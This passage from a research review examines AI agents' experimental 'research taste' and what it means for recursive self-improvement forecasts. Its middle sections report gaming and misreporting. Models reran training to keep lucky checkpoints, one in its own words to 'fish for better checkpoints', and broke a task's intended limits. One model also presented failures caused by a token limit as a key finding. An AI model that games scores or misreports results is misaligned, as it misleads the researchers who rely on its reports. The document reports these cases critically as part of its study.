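| Question | Station | Codex | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing agent form internal plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
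| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do recurrent networks represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |

On the game-playing question, removing both mechanisms lowered Station's result from 75.8% to 57.9%. That is still far above Codex's result, so the mechanisms account for only about a quarter of Station's lead. The rest must come from something else, such as the mix of models or the agents' freedom to follow separate directions and build on each other's papers. Du and Chung gave every system the same total experiment time, but the amount of reasoning each system did may have differed.

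To look for plans inside the game-playing agent, a researcher trains a small "probe" to read a future move or state from the agent's internal signals, then changes those signals to see whether the agent's behaviour changes too. Codex and AI Scientist-v2 tended to choose unsuitable things to probe for, which undermined their later experiments. Station's agents chose better probes but often failed to turn them into good tests of cause and effect. They did not discover that the game-playing agent plans both forwards and backwards.

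The question about time required the agents to train the networks themselves. The agents often worked on improving the networks' memory, which gave them a score to raise although the question had none, and paid less attention to how the networks remember and forget. Du and Chung call this kind of drift the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

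These results suggest that Kirgis and colleagues' repeat in Codex does not settle whether the scaffold affected their results. Codex also did badly in Du and Chung's study, while a very different arrangement of similar models did much better. But recovering a list of findings is easier than writing an acceptable paper. A report can earn points for ten loosely connected results, and the Personas and TabPFN papers might also have earned some if marked against such a list. The game-playing paper dates from 2025, so the models may have seen it in training, although Codex also used GPT-5.5 and scored 6.1%. A GPT-5.5 agent marked the reports, and a blinded expert assessment largely agreed with its marks.

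Forcing agents to persist would have helped the Personas agent test all three of its planned methods properly, but it could also keep an agent working on something hopeless. Du and Chung report that their agents still put considerable effort into directions that human researchers find uninteresting.

### The same habits when there is a score

An agent also did poorly on research questions that have a score, which suggests that the missing score is not the whole problem. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five award-winning conference papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, older methods and scoring scripts. The agent had to invent its own method. In 15 runs, an agent based on GPT-5 beat the older methods once, and it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Its results stopped improving after about nine hours.

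The agents failed in familiar ways, through impatience, overconfidence in weak hypotheses and poor use of time and money. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable. The one successful run, on a method for explaining time-series predictions, also beat the human authors' solution, which shows that an agent can occasionally do better than its average result suggests. A budget of $10 to $20 per run makes this a harsh test, and all these models are much older than the top performers on TasteVal.

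More recent models still had this problem with a larger budget. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU hours each to find a better way to train language models after pre-training. They compared the results with a human-developed method from a paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5 found no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for slower training and excluded gains from breaking the task's intended limits.

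Because the agents in Owen and Bye's study had a score to improve, both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Kirgis and colleagues found no deception of this kind in the shadow evaluations, which had no score. Their agents started with attractive claims and gave them up, if anything too readily. A reader could detect the misuse of the score by rerunning the method. An agent that honestly tests the wrong thing is harder to catch, because every number in its paper can be correct.

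### Newer models on Epoch AI's own work

The tasks Epoch AI drew from its own work often have no single score to improve. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. An agent that scored 100% on a task would meet Epoch's standard for employees, so Epoch could hand that task over to it.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The models were good at suggesting research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out. Africa and Nguyen saw something similar in Opus 4.8, an older model.

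In one pilot, GPT-6 Astra tested other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Repeating only the empty runs with a higher limit would have been an easy way to check whether the limit had caused the failures. Nothing in the task told Astra to do this, and the conclusion would have looked reasonable to anyone who didn't check the settings.

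In the November round that Hong reported, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of general capability. An index built from benchmarks may therefore poorly predict how well a model does work that requires judgement. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it harder for them to notice that a first attempt needed replacing.

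FrontierML, a benchmark from the company Synthetic Sciences, comes closer to testing the choice of experiments alone. Agents have 12 hours on H100 GPUs to devise their own experiments and measures of success. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* article of November 2026, all five models tested on the benchmark's 25 challenges fell short of the target.

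## Effects on the pace of AI research

If agents choose better experiments, an AI company gets more research out of the same computers. It can use the results to build better models, which may in turn choose better experiments. How much this loop speeds up research depends partly on how scarce computing time is.

Suppose a project takes 20 runs, one after another, and each run needs half a day of coding and a day and a half on GPUs, so the project takes 40 days. If agents made the coding instant, the project would still take 30 days, and only faster hardware or fewer runs could shorten it further. Choosing experiments well enough to reach the same result in 10 runs would cut the time to 15 days, as would doubling the hardware's speed. A team with plenty of idle GPUs gains less from choosing well, because it can try several candidates at once and keep the best.

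Experiments seem to use most of the computing power that AI companies devote to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. OpenAI says compute may limit progress more as other bottlenecks shrink. Nobody knows how far extra researchers, human or AI, could make up for a lack of compute. The paper cites one inconclusive attempt to estimate this.

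### Faster hardware and more hardware

TasteVal's experiments run one at a time, so a 2x compute multiplier is like having a GPU twice as fast rather than a second GPU.

Say a team is looking for the best learning rate within some range, and the scores have one peak and no noise. If the team uses each result to place the next run, a standard search method narrows the range to 1% of its original width in 11 runs. If it launches every run at once, it needs about 200 evenly spaced runs. With enough machines, launching them all at once saves ten rounds of waiting but uses about 18 times as much GPU time.

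Adding machines does not speed up research when the idea for one experiment depends on the results of others. The agents that trained a simulated robot, described in the section on changing beliefs, came up with adding sidesteps to the training data only after two other ideas had produced poor results, so they could not have run all three experiments at once. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research and development.

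### Taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, makes its forecasts with a simulation called the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It gives dates for milestones such as fully automated coding and superintelligence, which the group defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In the model, research effort is research taste multiplied by experiment throughput. AIs replace the human researchers they outperform, and a company's taste is the average of the researchers who remain. It rises slowly while AIs replace only the weakest people, then faster once everyone relies on the AIs' taste. Research effort then improves the company's software:

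dS/dt = S^(1−β) × taste × throughput

Here S is software efficiency, and β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Better software also raises effective compute (training compute multiplied by S), which gives the AIs better taste. Taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute. If hardware and throughput stay fixed, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β).

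When m is larger than β, the model produces a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. With β = 1 and m = 1.2, for example, each doubling of software efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first took 12 months, the next two would take 10.4 and 9.1 months. In the model, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, though physical limits would prevent this in practice. With m = 0.8, each doubling would take 15% longer than the one before.

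### Putting TasteVal's trend into the model

The model requires the rate at which taste improves with general capability, not the rate per month. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared TasteVal results with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general capability. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points (95% interval 3.1 to 8.8), compared with every 15.7 points before. At the recent rate, one extra point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, makes a model about 16% more compute-efficient.

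In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, used parameters that imply a doubling about every 8 points. Jaffe and Sherburn changed this to a doubling every 4.6 points and ran 10,000 simulations.

| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

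Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The results depend on four assumptions:

- Taste improves as fast per ECI point in frontier research as it does on TasteVal's single-GPU tasks.
- The rate since GPT-5.2 continues for as long as the forecast runs.
- The parts of taste that TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate.
- Kokotajlo's other parameters are reasonable.

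Kokotajlo's rate of 8 points lies within TasteVal's interval, so the measurements do not rule out the value that Jaffe and Sherburn replaced. The parameters also predate the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The table is therefore better evidence of how sensitive the model is to this rate than of when superintelligence will arrive.

### Taste in a model of self-sustaining progress

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires that

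return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at about 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. ECI scores have risen by about 6.5 points each time training compute grew 2.7-fold, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Each ECI point must then increase research effort by more than 1/6.5 = 0.154, or about 15%.

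Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual productivity gain is 9% per ECI point. Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude models had gained 16 ECI points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. This gives ln(4)/16 = 0.087 per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

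They leave research taste to future work. In their model, more capable AI helps only by getting more research out of the compute that runs the AI researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn add a second benefit, which is that better taste gets more out of the compute that runs the experiments. A doubling every 4.6 points is worth ln(2)/4.6 = 0.151 per point, so the condition becomes

0.151 × s_E + γ × s_K > 0.154

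Here s_E is the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI, and s_K is the share that goes to running AI researchers. γ is the return to making those researchers more capable, which Cunningham and colleagues put between 0.15 and 0.3. The table gives the left-hand side for two ways of dividing the spending.

| Division of research spending | γ = 0.15 | γ = 0.20 | γ = 0.30 |
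|---|---|---|---|
| Half on experiments, half on AI researchers | 0.150 | 0.175 | 0.225 |
| A third each on experiments, AI researchers and people | 0.100 | 0.117 | 0.150 |

If a lab spends nothing on people, progress sustains itself for almost any division of the budget when γ is above about 0.21, which covers most of the estimated range. Spending on people weakens the loop because, in this calculation, better models do not make them more productive. If people receive a third of the budget, progress sustains itself only if γ is in the upper half of the range and experiments take no more than about 30% of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of training models, so a lab would have to change a great deal to meet the condition.

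The calculation also assumes that γ does not already include the benefit of better taste. If it does, that benefit is counted twice. The estimate of γ combines two studies of older models, and TasteVal's rate is also uncertain. With an even split between experiments and AI researchers, γ would have to exceed 0.16 at a doubling every 4.6 points, and would have to exceed 0.23 at a doubling every 8.8 points, the slow end of TasteVal's interval.

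### Why the effect could be smaller

TasteVal gives every model its research problem, and the shadow evaluations suggest that agents do much worse when they have to decide what would count as an answer. If agents improve more slowly at choosing problems than at choosing experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn's forecasts are upper bounds.

Progress on TasteVal has also come from tuning and recombining known methods, and such improvements may run out. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could produce a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute for that process to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most with work whose results take little compute to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures.

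Frontier experiments are also much larger than TasteVal's and take longer to evaluate, so a lab has fewer chances to learn from results. Some improvements may not show up in small runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pre-training algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If many improvements help only in larger models, a lab with better taste but fixed hardware would eventually find less to improve. The agents that Owen and Bye tested had far more GPU time than TasteVal allows but still fell far short of a human-developed method.

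### Why the effect could be larger

On TasteVal, the best model's average run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's, so a lab could spend far more on each agent. Jaffe and Sherburn also did little to tune their setup. In early trials, a small change that made better use of cached prompts cut the tested model's fees to about a fifth without affecting its performance. When they made Opus 5.0 keep thinking during experiments, its performance improved by an estimated 1.4 months of progress on the recent trend, although this could have been chance.

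However, a larger budget or a better scaffold would mainly raise the multiplier's level, while both forecasts depend on its growth rate. Two of Jaffe and Sherburn's other arguments, both untested, concern growth. They suggest that AI companies may not yet train models directly for experimental taste, in which case the trend is a by-product of general improvement and direct training could speed it up. They also think the multiplier is probably growing faster for parallel compute, which frontier labs use heavily, than for the serial compute they measured.

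### Who decides inside AI companies

Agents' research taste can increase what a company gets from its compute only to the extent that agents choose the experiments. OpenAI's September 2026 breakdown of agent use follows Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty research tasks in six phases. The "Decide" phase covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources, and the "Design" phase covers research ideas and engineering plans. OpenAI found that high-level planning was a minimal fraction of what agents wrote, while the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs grew notably. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

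METR reported in May 2026 that it had found no evidence of agents setting research agendas, but statements from November suggest that agents have since begun to contribute ideas. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers interviewed for OpenAI's November report still criticized agents' research judgement. They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but that Codex had helped produce key insights about pre-training for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's position is that "humans are still central to AI development".

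Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude led a task if it completed most of it from a broad request under human supervision, so a person may still have chosen the task. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The Rundown AI reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, probably mostly because of help from AI. That figure does not separate better choices of experiment from faster coding.

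Cunningham and colleagues cite a more direct test, in which Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. This is evidence that agents could take over more of these decisions, but it does not show that Anthropic has let them do so.
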